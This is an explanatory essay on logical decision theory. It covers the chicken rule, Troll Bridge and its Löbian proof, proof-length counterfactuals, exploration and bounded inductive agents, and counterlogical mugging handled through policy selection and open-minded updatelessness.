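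The chicken rule is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. For such an agent, the problem of spurious proofs becomes EDT's problem of conditioning on something with probability zero. The obvious equivalent of the rule is to take any action that has probability zero. But Benson-Tilsen warns that in a framework for probabilities over logical theories by Paul Christiano and colleagues, this may only ensure that the action has an infinitesimal probability, one smaller than every positive real number.

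*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats exploration with a small fixed probability as the counterpart of the chicken rule. *Musings on Exploration* points out that estimates conditional on rare events are less reliable, because they require dividing by a small probability. If an agent takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.001 in the probability that it takes the action and succeeds becomes an error of 0.1 in its estimated chance of success. Making exploration rarer reduces the danger from bad actions but makes the estimates worse.

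A probabilistic agent might keep its exploration step despite these difficulties. The commenter who defended the chicken rule argues that an agent wouldn't remove exploration if it could see that exploration was useful. The commenter also reports that Löb's theorem fails if "PA proves" is replaced by "the agent assigns a probability of at least 95%". Conclusions about self-modification that rely on the theorem may therefore not carry over to probabilistic agents.

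Chris Leong objects that the rule hides the underlying problem. He imagines an agent that pictures the number 5 or 10 just before choosing it, and never otherwise. A scan of the agent's brain might show that it will picture 5, without anyone first proving which bill it will take. But if it were to take the $10, it would have pictured 10. Supposing that it takes the $10 therefore leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff can be proved. Leong argues that the chicken rule doesn't prevent the agent from proving something about a correlate of its choice in this way.

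Leong's example doesn't defeat an agent with an oracle. If supposing that the agent takes the $10 leads to a contradiction, PA also proves that it doesn't take the $10, and the chicken rule covers that proof. A comment on *controlling constant programs* makes the same logical point about an agent that proves two different payoffs for one action. The example is a bigger threat to a program with a limited search, which might find the absurd payoff before it has combined the facts into a proof that it doesn't take the action.

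His broader complaint is that the rule excludes one kind of contradiction without saying how to construct a counterfactual. Nesov raises a similar doubt in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He first thought it important that the rule gives the agent a consistent theory of each action's consequences, but then noticed that a designer could get much the same result by replacing every copy of the agent with an equivalent program that can't be analyzed in PA. The designer would still face the old difficulty of finding the copies.

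## Troll Bridge: a failure that the chicken rule causes

An agent with the chicken rule evaluates an action it won't take by looking at models of PA that contain a false "proof" that the agent won't take that action. Benja Fallenstein found a problem in which the payoff depends on whether there is such a proof. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, and 10 otherwise. A program that always takes action 1 gets 10, because a consistent theory can't prove that the program does anything else.

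Modal UDT, which looks for proofs of the best outcome first, takes action 2 and gets 5, because PA proves the statement X, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Suppose that PA proves X. The agent's search ends no later than when it checks whether action 2 pays 5, because that has an easy proof. So if the agent takes action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or a proof that it pays 5. An action can't have two payoffs, so that proof and the proof of X together imply in PA that the agent doesn't take action 1. Under the rules of the problem, action 1 then pays 0, as X states. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X.

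Every model of PA in which the agent takes action 1 also contains a "proof" that it doesn't. The agent therefore judges action 1 entirely by models in which the exception applies, even though no such proof exists in the real world.

The optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't cover Troll Bridge. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that uses a stronger theory than PA, but one can restate the problem in terms of that theory.

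Fallenstein was more troubled that the failure gives no warning. If a world rewards action 1 when PA is consistent and action 2 when it isn't, modal UDT can't prove anything about either action and falls back on its default, so the gap in its knowledge is at least visible. Here, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the agent takes the better one. Proof-based counterfactuals therefore imply, as they did for evil problems, that the agent itself could not have done better, but this time that seems wrong.

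### The troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski presents a better-known problem of this kind and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade, which is unpleasant but safe, or use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll will blow up the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, the troll checks whether PA is inconsistent. Crossing the bridge has a utility of −10 if PA is inconsistent and +10 if it isn't, and staying off has a utility of 0. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility, and stays off the bridge if it can prove nothing.

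PA is presumably consistent, so the agent could cross and collect 10. It stays off because PA proves X, which is now "if the agent crosses, it gets −10":

1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing pays +10 or 0, since it prefers the 0 from staying off to −10.
3. That proof contradicts X unless the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
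4. A false antecedent implies anything, so PA also proves that crossing pays +10. PA can verify that this proof exists and that it makes the agent cross, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA has now proved a contradiction. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Therefore, if PA proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

A commenter objected that Demski's original wording applied Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. Here that supposition ends at step 5, so the objection doesn't apply. *pitfalls with proofs* (2022) explains the central idea informally, using an agent called Rob. If Rob proved that crossing would blow up the bridge and then crossed, he would be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge.

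Demski accepts the agent's decision not to cross in this version. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which an agent reasoning in PA can't prove, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't justify crossing. He objects to the agent's reasoning because it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but is instead certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

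The payoff in this version depends only on the action and on a fixed fact about PA, so the optimality theorem applies. An agent whose theory includes "PA is consistent" can prove that crossing yields +10, and crosses. But if the troll instead checks the consistency of this stronger theory, the agent again does not cross.

Demski compares the agent to an EDT agent that gives up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. In Troll Bridge, the lesion corresponds to an inconsistency, which would make the agent cross and would also make the troll blow up the bridge. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a symptom of the inconsistency. Demski takes this to show that proof-based decision theory is essentially a form of EDT, since both add the action to what the agent knows and see what follows.

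### Refusing to risk a millionth of a unit

An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better, because it can consider its logic very likely consistent and accept the risk that it isn't. Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability zero to anything it can refute. Its version of the chicken rule is to take any action that it gives probability zero. Otherwise it conditions on each action, as EDT does, and takes the one with the higher expected utility, staying off the bridge if they are equal. In this version of the problem, if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero, the troll blows up the bridge.

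Suppose the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10, and crosses anyway. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off, so it didn't cross to get more utility. Its probability of crossing must have been zero, so the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent's argument against crossing does not depend on the size of the loss. If the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001 and the gain from a safe crossing were still 10, an ordinary gambler would cross as long as she thought the chance of crossing safely was above about one in ten million. The agent would still refuse, even if it thought its logic was 99.9% likely to be consistent. Conditioning on crossing discards every world in which it stays off the bridge, leaving only those in which the chicken rule made it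 cross, and the bridge explodes in all of them.

Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help much. If the agent crosses when the expected utilities are equal, Demski has the troll blow up the bridge in that case too, and the same proof still works.

Real agents don't know all the consequences of their beliefs, but Demski thinks the argument needs only an agent that believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this proof. A commenter replied that Löb's theorem concerns provability in PA, whereas a limited agent can find only finitely many proofs. Demski answered that Andrew Critch has proved a version of the theorem for limited proof searches. He added that applying it requires further assumptions, because a limited search might not find the right proof about itself.

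### Crossing safely for years, then stopping

The agent can't learn that the bridge holds by crossing at random now and then, because that also counts as crossing for a dumb reason. Demski shows that random exploration is closely related to the chicken rule.

| Rule | When the agent takes action a | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken rule | It proves that it won't take a | |
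| Zero-probability rule | Its probability of taking a is 0 | Probability zero replaces a proof |
| Small-probability rule | Its probability of taking a is below ε | The agent treats very small probabilities like zero |
| Random exploration | A random source tells it to, with a small fixed probability | The unpredictability comes from outside the agent |

The first two rules are identical if the agent gives probability zero to exactly the statements it can refute. The chicken rule guarantees that each action happens in some model the agent can reason about, whereas exploration ensures that the agent actually experiences taking each one.

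A troll facing an exploring agent therefore blows up the bridge if the agent crosses in order to explore, or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent crosses in a round where it has proved that crossing yields −10. It didn't expect to gain by crossing, so either it was exploring or its probability of crossing was zero. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10 without first assuming that it has such a proof.

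Demski claims that an agent that bases its decisions on the market prices in a logical inductor may cross for a long time, reliably collecting 10, then find the Löbian proof and never cross again. The earlier safe crossings don't refute the proof, because it holds only for rounds late enough that the agent would already have found it. Demski omits the derivation for this case, so the claim is less secure than those about the simpler agents.

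Agents that don't reason logically have a milder problem. If a typical reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, starts out expecting crossing to go well, it crosses for that reason, the troll leaves the bridge intact, and the agent grows more confident. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only to explore, and each explosion makes it more pessimistic. The logical agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs are.

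### Offering the agent a way across

Suppose that before reaching the bridge, the probabilistic agent can replace itself with a program that always crosses. No published result seems to cover this case, but what the agent would do follows from the definitions and depends on what the troll checks.

If the troll reacts only to the chicken rule, the replacement is safe, because it has no chicken rule. The agent can prove that accepting the replacement yields +10, so it accepts, which means its original procedure is not reflectively consistent on this problem.

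If the troll checks whether PA is inconsistent, the agent declines. Assume that the agent declines when the options are equal and gives some probability to everything PA doesn't refute. Suppose it has a proof that accepting yields −10, and accepts anyway. No outcome is worse than −10, so it must have accepted because of the chicken rule, which means PA proves that it doesn't accept. PA can also prove that the agent accepts in that case, so PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge under the replacement. By Löb's theorem, accepting yields −10.

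The reasoning that keeps the agent off the bridge also stops it from changing itself into an agent that would cross. The agent is reflectively consistent here, but it gets 0 and rejects a change that would in fact have brought it 10. It would never notice the flaw and repair it, so a designer can't rely on it to do so.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Gurkenglas argues that the proof-based agent is perfectly sane. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent agent can do that, so it should not cross.

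Demski answers with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She then thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the four moves. She concludes that she would bungle them too, so she plays something else. Demski thinks she should work out what the move leads to before asking what it reveals about her.

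Gurkenglas points out that a player's skill can vary from day to day. If a tempting move is one she tends to make on bad days, it makes sense to allow for further mistakes after it. Demski concedes this but still rejects the circular case, where the move looks bad only because bad moves would follow it, and bad moves would follow only because making it would show that she is playing badly. He allows that the proof-based agent may not be reasoning in this circular way. Since it can never prove the bridge safe, it has an independent reason to think that only a broken version of itself would cross. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. It rules this out only because of the proof.

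That distinction seems right. Gurkenglas's defence explains why an agent that demands certainty stays off the bridge, but not why an agent willing to gamble would turn down a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of a millionth.

Another commenter defends the idea that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. The commenter argues that if someone reasoning in PA saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent, so in that sense the ball also controls whether PA is consistent. Demski replies that an agent using PA can prove that no ball does both, so the agent is sure that the world is consistent and is unsure only whether PA is.

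Others accept that the implication is true but deny that the agent should choose by it. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge can correctly infer that its logic has failed and that an explosion is coming. But the agent is deciding whether to step, so it should consider only what stepping would cause. Eisenstat gives a similar diagnosis in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The proof search causes the action, but the argument starts from the action and infers what the search must have found, which he calls "causally backwards". Surgery on a causal graph would cut the link from the search to the action before inferring what follows, but Eisenstat says that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logic.

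One could also argue that Troll Bridge is too hard and that no theory of counterfactuals should have to solve it. Demski finds this more plausible than calling the agent's counterfactual reasonable. A commenter strengthened the argument by expanding "dumb reason" to include crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad. Then no agent with sensible expectations about not crossing could cross safely, whatever counterfactuals it used. Demski replies that this troll assumes proofs are the right way to judge actions, and that a fair troll should punish only reasoning that a theory's own defenders would call bad.

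He later proposed two tests for a real Troll Bridge problem, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could just cross and be fine. A troll that blows up everyone without a record of safe crossings passes the first test but fails the second, because nobody can build up such a record. The purely logical troll passes both. Its behavior doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, and if PA is consistent, a person who crossed on a coin toss would get 10. The complaint that the problem is too hard has more force for the exploring agent, because the troll in that version punishes how the agent chooses.

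Demski doesn't expect many agents to meet trolls. He mentions that alien superintelligences might trick human-made AI, but says this is not high on his list of concerns. He uses the example to test whether a theory has the right counterfactuals. The chicken rule makes proof-based agents fail on Troll Bridge, but removing it would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which he considers much more common.

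### Trusting the shorter proof

Troll Bridge began as an argument against a different repair. At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could identify genuine counterfactuals. On his proposal, if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is what would really follow from φ. Most participants assumed this was false, but started calling it the "trolljecture" after many failed attempts to find a counterexample.

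In Eisenstat's counterexample, action 1 would intuitively yield 10, but PA proves that it yields 0 and has no proof that it yields 10. Eisenstat also has a version in which both proofs exist, so the failure doesn't depend on comparing a proof with no proof at all. He limits the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols. PA can then prove that action 1 yields 10 by simulating the agent and showing that it takes action 2, which makes any claim about what happens if it takes action 1 vacuously true. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n symbols, because the agent would have found a shorter one and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, so raising the limit makes the wrong answer look better by comparison.

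*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the conjecture using a measure of distance based on proof length, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* builds the original idea into a variant of logical induction. It gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but has to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of number, which it calls "valuations". Relying on short proofs makes impossible suppositions usable, but a short proof can run from effects to causes as easily as from causes to effects.

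### Learning from what happens

The LessWrong user Nisan designed an agent that gets its counterfactuals from exploration. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. The agent's observation encodes a hidden state of the world and whether exploration is about to force an action. To evaluate an action, the agent infers the hidden state, forgets the rest of the observation, and conditions on taking the action. It can always condition on the action because exploration might have forced it. The agent isn't told how observations correspond to hidden states, so it uses the correspondence that gives the highest expected utility under its prior.

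Nisan proved that this agent gets as much utility as any agent that has to explore equally often. Its estimate for the action it takes is also usually accurate. If it explores once in 10,000 rounds, the estimate in the other rounds is off by at most 4% of the maximum utility, with at least 99% probability.

These theorems assume that the payoff depends only on the action and the hidden state, so a troll that reacts to exploration doesn't fit the framework. Nisan expects that the agent would avoid crossing in an extended framework that included one. One possible remedy, which Nisan had not worked out, is to explore at every stage of the agent's thinking, so that if the troll punishes exploration at one stage, exploration at the previous stage still succeeds.

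*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use counterfactual payoffs. It illustrates the problem with them using a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. Even a deterministic agent that knew everything could not take the better option, because whichever one it takes, the other is worth more. In the paper's theory, the second option has no payoff in rounds where the agent doesn't choose it.

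Their agent faces a long sequence of decisions, and in each round it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again by following its advice. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

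Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder picks the option, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that bid more than they earn run out of money. Small allowances let every hypothesis bid again from time to time.

Rewards in the theory run from 0 to 1, so in a repeated Troll Bridge, let an explosion give a reward of 0, staying off 1/2 and a safe crossing 1. If the bridge holds during tests, the hypothesis "cross, and get 1" always delivers the reward it promises. An agent that meets the criterion can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so it ends up crossing almost every time. A proof that crossing is disastrous doesn't prevent this, because it can enter only as a hypothesis that promises a low reward for crossing, which gives the agent no reason to stop. The Löbian argument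 fails because proving that crossing is bad no longer guarantees that the agent stays off.

If the troll counts a test as a dumb reason for crossing and blows up the bridge, the hypothesis loses 1 in each test, and the agent may reject the hypothesis permanently. The agent still averages at least 1/2, so its tests must become increasingly rare.

This security comes only in the limit. The theory doesn't determine what the agent should do at a single bridge, and it permits any amount of bad behaviour early on. The agent also considers only the current round's reward, and it has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects. This is tolerable if the agent returns for the next round after being blown up, but not if an explosion is final. One advantage over other learning methods is that the criterion doesn't require the agent to choose at random.

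### Counterfactuals that can disagree with a proof

An agent that pays less attention to logic may also keep crossing. If a logical inductor limits how many bets each trader can make, traders may be unable to make the agent believe the Löbian proof. Demski finds this interesting but unprincipled, because an agent with better-organized beliefs would then make worse decisions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he looks for a solution in which the agent believes everything it has proved and still crosses.

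He proposes treating counterfactual beliefs as separate from conditional ones. In the most permissive version, the agent can believe almost anything about what an action would lead to, provided the belief comes true when it takes the action. Such an agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 and still believe that it would get +10 if it crossed. The Löbian argument then fails, because a proof that crossing is bad no longer implies that the agent would cross only because of the chicken rule.

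But an agent with that much freedom could also two-box in Newcomb's problem. Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone could offer it bets that it would accept and that together guarantee a loss. He concludes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in every situation that actually arises but may differ in hypothetical ones.

Suppose an agent of this kind faces Troll Bridge, and its conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both +10. If it had proved that crossing pays −10, its conditional expectation would fall, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at +10. It would then cross for a good reason, and the bridge would hold. The Löbian argument therefore fails, no such proof exists, and the two expectations never differ in the real world. A troll could punish the hypothetical difference itself, but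 it would then be punishing every agent that doesn't reason like EDT. Since EDT doesn't cross either, no agent could cross, and not crossing would no longer be a mistake.

The difficulty is making the agent learn the right counterfactuals. Demski considers repeated Newcomb problems with $1 in the small box and a possible $10 in the big one. Let p be the agent's probability of one-boxing. Under a causal hypothesis, one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 10p + 1. Under a rival hypothesis, which is correct, they are worth 10 and 1. Suppose the agent one-boxes as an experiment and finds $10. It now knows that it one-boxed, so p is 1, and under the causal hypothesis two-boxing would have paid 11. Nothing ever contradicts this, because the agent didn't two-box. The correct hypothesis loses its bet, and the agent may go on favouring two-boxing forever.

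Refunding every bet about an action the agent doesn't take would remove this unearned advantage. Ordinary conditional probabilities work like refunded bets, but they change when the agent proves that crossing implies an explosion, which brings back the original problem. Demski wants a new kind of conditional bet, in which a proof of "B implies A" doesn't force the probability of A given B to 1. He calls this a radical departure from the usual definition of conditional probability, and he has not constructed such bets. They would also give no useful information about an action with probability zero, so he expects that the agent would still need the chicken rule. He thinks the rule would be harmless with these bets, because an agent that crossed might have done so because its bets favoured crossing.

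## Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact instead of a coin

Instead of flipping a coin, Omega can pick a distant digit of π that the agent has never computed. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on an even digit. Before calculating the digit, the agent gives each parity a probability of one half, so paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is even. Unlike a world where the coin landed heads, a world where this digit is odd contradicts the definition of π. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) calls the problem "counterlogical mugging".

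Ordinary bets on mathematics have the same structure. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), Demski imagines that Omega can offer an agent, Sandy, favourable bets on distant digits of π. Nobody enforces the bets, so Omega offers them only if it predicts that Sandy will pay when she loses. Once Sandy has seen a losing digit, paying gains her nothing. If she decides by her latest beliefs, she will refuse to pay, so Omega will never offer her a bet. She would therefore like to keep the beliefs she decides by fixed.

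Sandy might bet on any mathematical question, so she would have to avoid updating her beliefs about all of them. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Slepnev concludes that reflective consistency seems to require an unchanging prior over mathematical facts. An agent with such a prior would keep paying Omega even when the answer looked as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

### What Omega has to predict

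If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit were even. A commenter on Slepnev's post objects that this question may have no answer. An agent that checks the digit would find that it is odd, so there is no fact about what the agent would do after correctly finding that it is even.

Some versions of the problem create no conflict between the agent's early and late beliefs. Suppose Omega simulates the agent, tells the simulated agent that the digit is even, and lets it check. An agent could then pay unless its own calculation gives an even digit. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent discovers this and agrees to pay, so the real agent gets $10,000. If the digit is even, the agent keeps its $100. The beliefs conflict only if the agent takes Omega's word for the digit, or if Omega predicts how the agent would respond to a convincing but false calculation.

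In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a 2018 post by Demski, one reader formalizes the problem using proofs of three lengths. The agent can search only short proofs. Omega can search medium ones, which are enough to simulate the agent, but proving whether the digit is even or odd takes a long proof. If the digit is odd, Omega pays when it finds a medium proof that "the digit is even" implies "the agent pays". The agent can prove that paying yields −$100 if the digit is even and $10,000 if it is odd. The total is $9,900, so the agent pays.

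However, the agent has no such figure for refusing. If there were a medium proof that the digit is odd, "the digit is even" would imply anything, and Omega would reward every agent, including those that refuse. The agent cannot rule this out with short proofs, so it pays only because it cannot work out what refusing would bring. The reader concludes that an agent too weak to compute the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute. One reply is that an agent that uses probabilities could guess from experience that it is hard, as cryptographers do when they assume that a problem is hard.

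The agent also needs beliefs about how Omega chose its statement. When Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers $10,000 if they are true, the agent should always refuse to pay, even if it is unsure whether each statement is true. If Omega chooses fairly between true and false statements, a policy of paying does well on average. An agent following that policy might pay even when the statement is as absurd as "the second prime number is 4".

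### The same digit every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a version in which Omega returns every week forever, using the same digit each time. If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000 each week that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. By the agent's early beliefs, paying for k weeks has an expected value of $4,950k, so the agent should pay every time. If the digit is even, the agent loses $100 a week, or $5,200 after a year and $52,000 after ten, and knows it will never get anything back.

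Demski expects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week, but some of his readers disagree. One argues that the weekly visits are equivalent to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. This seems right, since repetition changes the size of the loss but not the argument for accepting it. Anyone who stops paying in week 100 because the digit is certainly even could have stopped for the same reason as soon as they computed it.

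Demski came to find another example in the post more persuasive. It works like the example of No-mega, the imagined predictor that rewards agents who would have refused Omega. A UDT agent's prior assigns probability one half to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to decide by updated beliefs. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses Omega on Earth, even though it can see that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard. An agent that updates would disregard the lizards once it saw that it was on Earth.

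An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and such a prior includes many strange worlds. A commenter suggests that lizards with opposite tastes might cancel each other out. Demski admits he overstated the problem but doubts that everything cancels.

### How much thinking to do first

An agent could fix its policy after some thought but before it has computed the digit. Let Pₛ be its beliefs after s steps of thinking, and let Pₜ be its beliefs at a later step t, when it acts. A policy r is now a program that takes the later beliefs as input and returns an action. The agent chooses

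r* = argmax over r of Eₛ[U | the agent follows r],

where Eₛ is the expectation under Pₛ, and then performs r*(Pₜ). Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, studies this method for agents whose beliefs come from a logical inductor. He lets s grow much more slowly than t, for example as its logarithm.

With Omega's payoffs, the agent chooses to pay if Pₛ gives an odd digit a probability above 1/101. It will therefore pay if s steps are enough to understand the offer but not enough to compute the digit. Its later self can still use everything it has learned in the meantime, except where the policy rules this out.

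If s is too small, the agent chooses its policy using a logical inductor's earliest probabilities, which can be almost anything. It may not understand what a prediction is or which of two sums is larger. Its later self must then follow an arbitrary policy, however much it has learned since. If s is too large, Pₛ already reflects the digit's value. An agent that has found an even digit will choose to refuse, and Omega can foresee this when the digit is odd.

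There may be no clear boundary between knowing too little and knowing too much. *Two Types of Updatelessness* gives the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Suppose the number is close to 10¹⁰⁰, and Omega rewards payers if it is prime and asks for $100 if it is not. The value of paying then changes several times as the agent thinks:

| What the agent knows after s steps | Probability of a prime | Value of paying |
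|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| How common primes are at this size | about 1/230 | about −$56 |
| Also that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number | about 1/61 | about $64 |
| A factor of the number | 0 | −$100 |

Each row follows from correct reasoning, and nothing in the problem indicates where to stop. Demski accepts that this is a trade-off. A smaller s lets the agent pay on easier mathematical questions, but it also requires the agent to take crazier possibilities seriously. He calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it doesn't specify how to choose s.

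In some problems, an agent gains by choosing its policy early and sacrifices nothing. Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing time than the agent. By the time the agent acts, it can work out what the predictor did, and is tempted to take both boxes. But if the agent has committed to one-boxing early enough, the predictor can work that out and will put the million in the box. Demski calls this "all-upside" updatelessness, because the agent that makes the choice also gets the million. Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case, because the agent pays to benefit a version of itself that it no longer believes exists. Demski suspects that the two kinds of case need separate mechanisms, with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and weaker ones for mixed-upside cases.

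Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, explains why ignoring the result of a calculation is harder than ignoring the result of a coin flip. In the usual models of the coin problem, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start. It can write a complete table of what to do after each observation, and its later selves just look up the answer. An agent that is still learning mathematics cannot write such a table, because its later selves will know things that it cannot yet express. It has to hand control to a more capable program that it does not fully understand. Garrabrant compares this to a person directing a more powerful AI. Some part of the agent must stay in charge throughout and be simple enough for the earliest self to run.

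Another approach is to look for beliefs that remain uncertain about the digits of π while becoming sensible about everything else. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tests a logical inductor that is given no mathematical axioms. This fails because a short program can generate the digits of π, and the inductor gives more weight to sequences with short descriptions. It therefore learns to predict the digits without being told what they mean. Demski proposed in 2015 treating the results of calculations as random observations and choosing a policy that covers all of them, including the impossible ones. But he concedes that any such random model will be a very rough approximation.

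Another suggestion is to add more stages, so that an even earlier self chooses how the early self will choose. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on the problem, answers that this only moves the trade-off to the earliest stage, where the agent can still choose before it has learned enough or after it has learned too much. In general, the agent cannot tell which information to ignore without first examining it.

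Policy selection also gives only a limited kind of reflective consistency. Demski expects the chosen policy would not want to replace itself with another program that runs equally fast, because it could work out what that program would do and do the same. But the agent can no longer reconsider which policy to use. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep doing so without wanting to undo its earlier choices.

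### Open-minded updatelessness

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) lets an agent replace its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. Updating only shifts probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind. An open-minded agent instead asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known about the new possibility. It then follows the best policy under that revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

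One example is a game of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her. She loses 10 if both dare, 1 if she swerves while he dares, and nothing if he swerves. An ordinary predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to dare whatever he does, so she adopts that policy. Then the opponent dares, and it occurs to her that he might be "crazy", meaning that he dares against everyone. Suppose she should have assigned this a probability of c at the start. Daring is then worth −10c and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 1/10. She does not raise c after seeing him dare, so she is still updateless about that observation.

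An ordinary predictor who knows that the idea will make Alice swerve can exploit this by daring in order to give her the idea. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always avoid such manipulation and also follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer to follow the revised prior and accept some exploitation.

How Alice should choose c is a harder question. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that rationality constrains how we respond to a new possibility much less than how we respond to new evidence. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of prior to a separate theory. In a comment on Demski's post, one of them says they also meant to allow changes that come from philosophical reflection on how to set priors.

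Neither kind of change clearly releases an agent from weekly payments. The agent had considered both parities from the start, so computing the digit introduces no new possibility. Macé and colleagues do not try to settle how their theory applies to mathematical uncertainty.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discusses a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent at time t chooses by the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), and f(t) grows without limit. Suppose f(t) is t/10, with time measured in weeks, and the agent computes the digit in week 10. It pays until week 99 and stops in week 100, when it starts choosing by its week-10 beliefs. If the digit is even, the agent loses $9,900 in total. If the digit is odd, it gains $990,000. Such an agent can also keep paying when Omega uses a fresh coin each week, because the beliefs it chooses by are always older than the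 coin. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show what an agent that never updates lacks, but he does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

He also sketches a way to justify paying only some of the time. Suppose the two possible worlds bargain, instead of the agent adding up their expected gains. Omega will come five times, and the agent starts with $500. A standard solution to bargaining problems, due to John Nash, maximizes the product of what the two sides end up with. If the agent pays k times, the product is

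(500 − 100k)(500 + 10,000k),

which is largest at k = 2, where it is 300 × 20,500 = 6,150,000. Paying five times would leave the even world with nothing. Demski describes the analysis as "hand-wavy", partly because the even world has no reason to join the bargain unless it gets something elsewhere in return.

Slepnev questions whether UDT needs any of this, since a UDT policy can already be "find out, then act on the answer". Suppose an agent's prior gives probability one half each to a rainbow world, where making rainbows is worth 100, and a puppy world, where making puppies is worth 90. The agent will see which world it is in. Demski replies that the policy of learning first may lose if the hypotheses are "nosy neighbours", meaning that each also assigns value to what happens in the other world. The right-hand column below shows the case where they value both worlds equally.

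| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever the agent learns is valuable | 95 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, the agent makes rainbows even after it learns that only puppies are valuable. Slepnev finds it hard to see why anyone would hold a nosy-neighbour hypothesis. Demski answers that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which is difficult to exclude without learning.

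### Would an open-minded agent stay open-minded?

An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning is not reflectively consistent on the weekly mugging if it trusts its early beliefs. In week 1, it can foresee that it will stop paying in week 100 if the digit is even. Each missed payment costs $4,950 on average according to its week-1 beliefs, so it would rewrite itself to pay forever.

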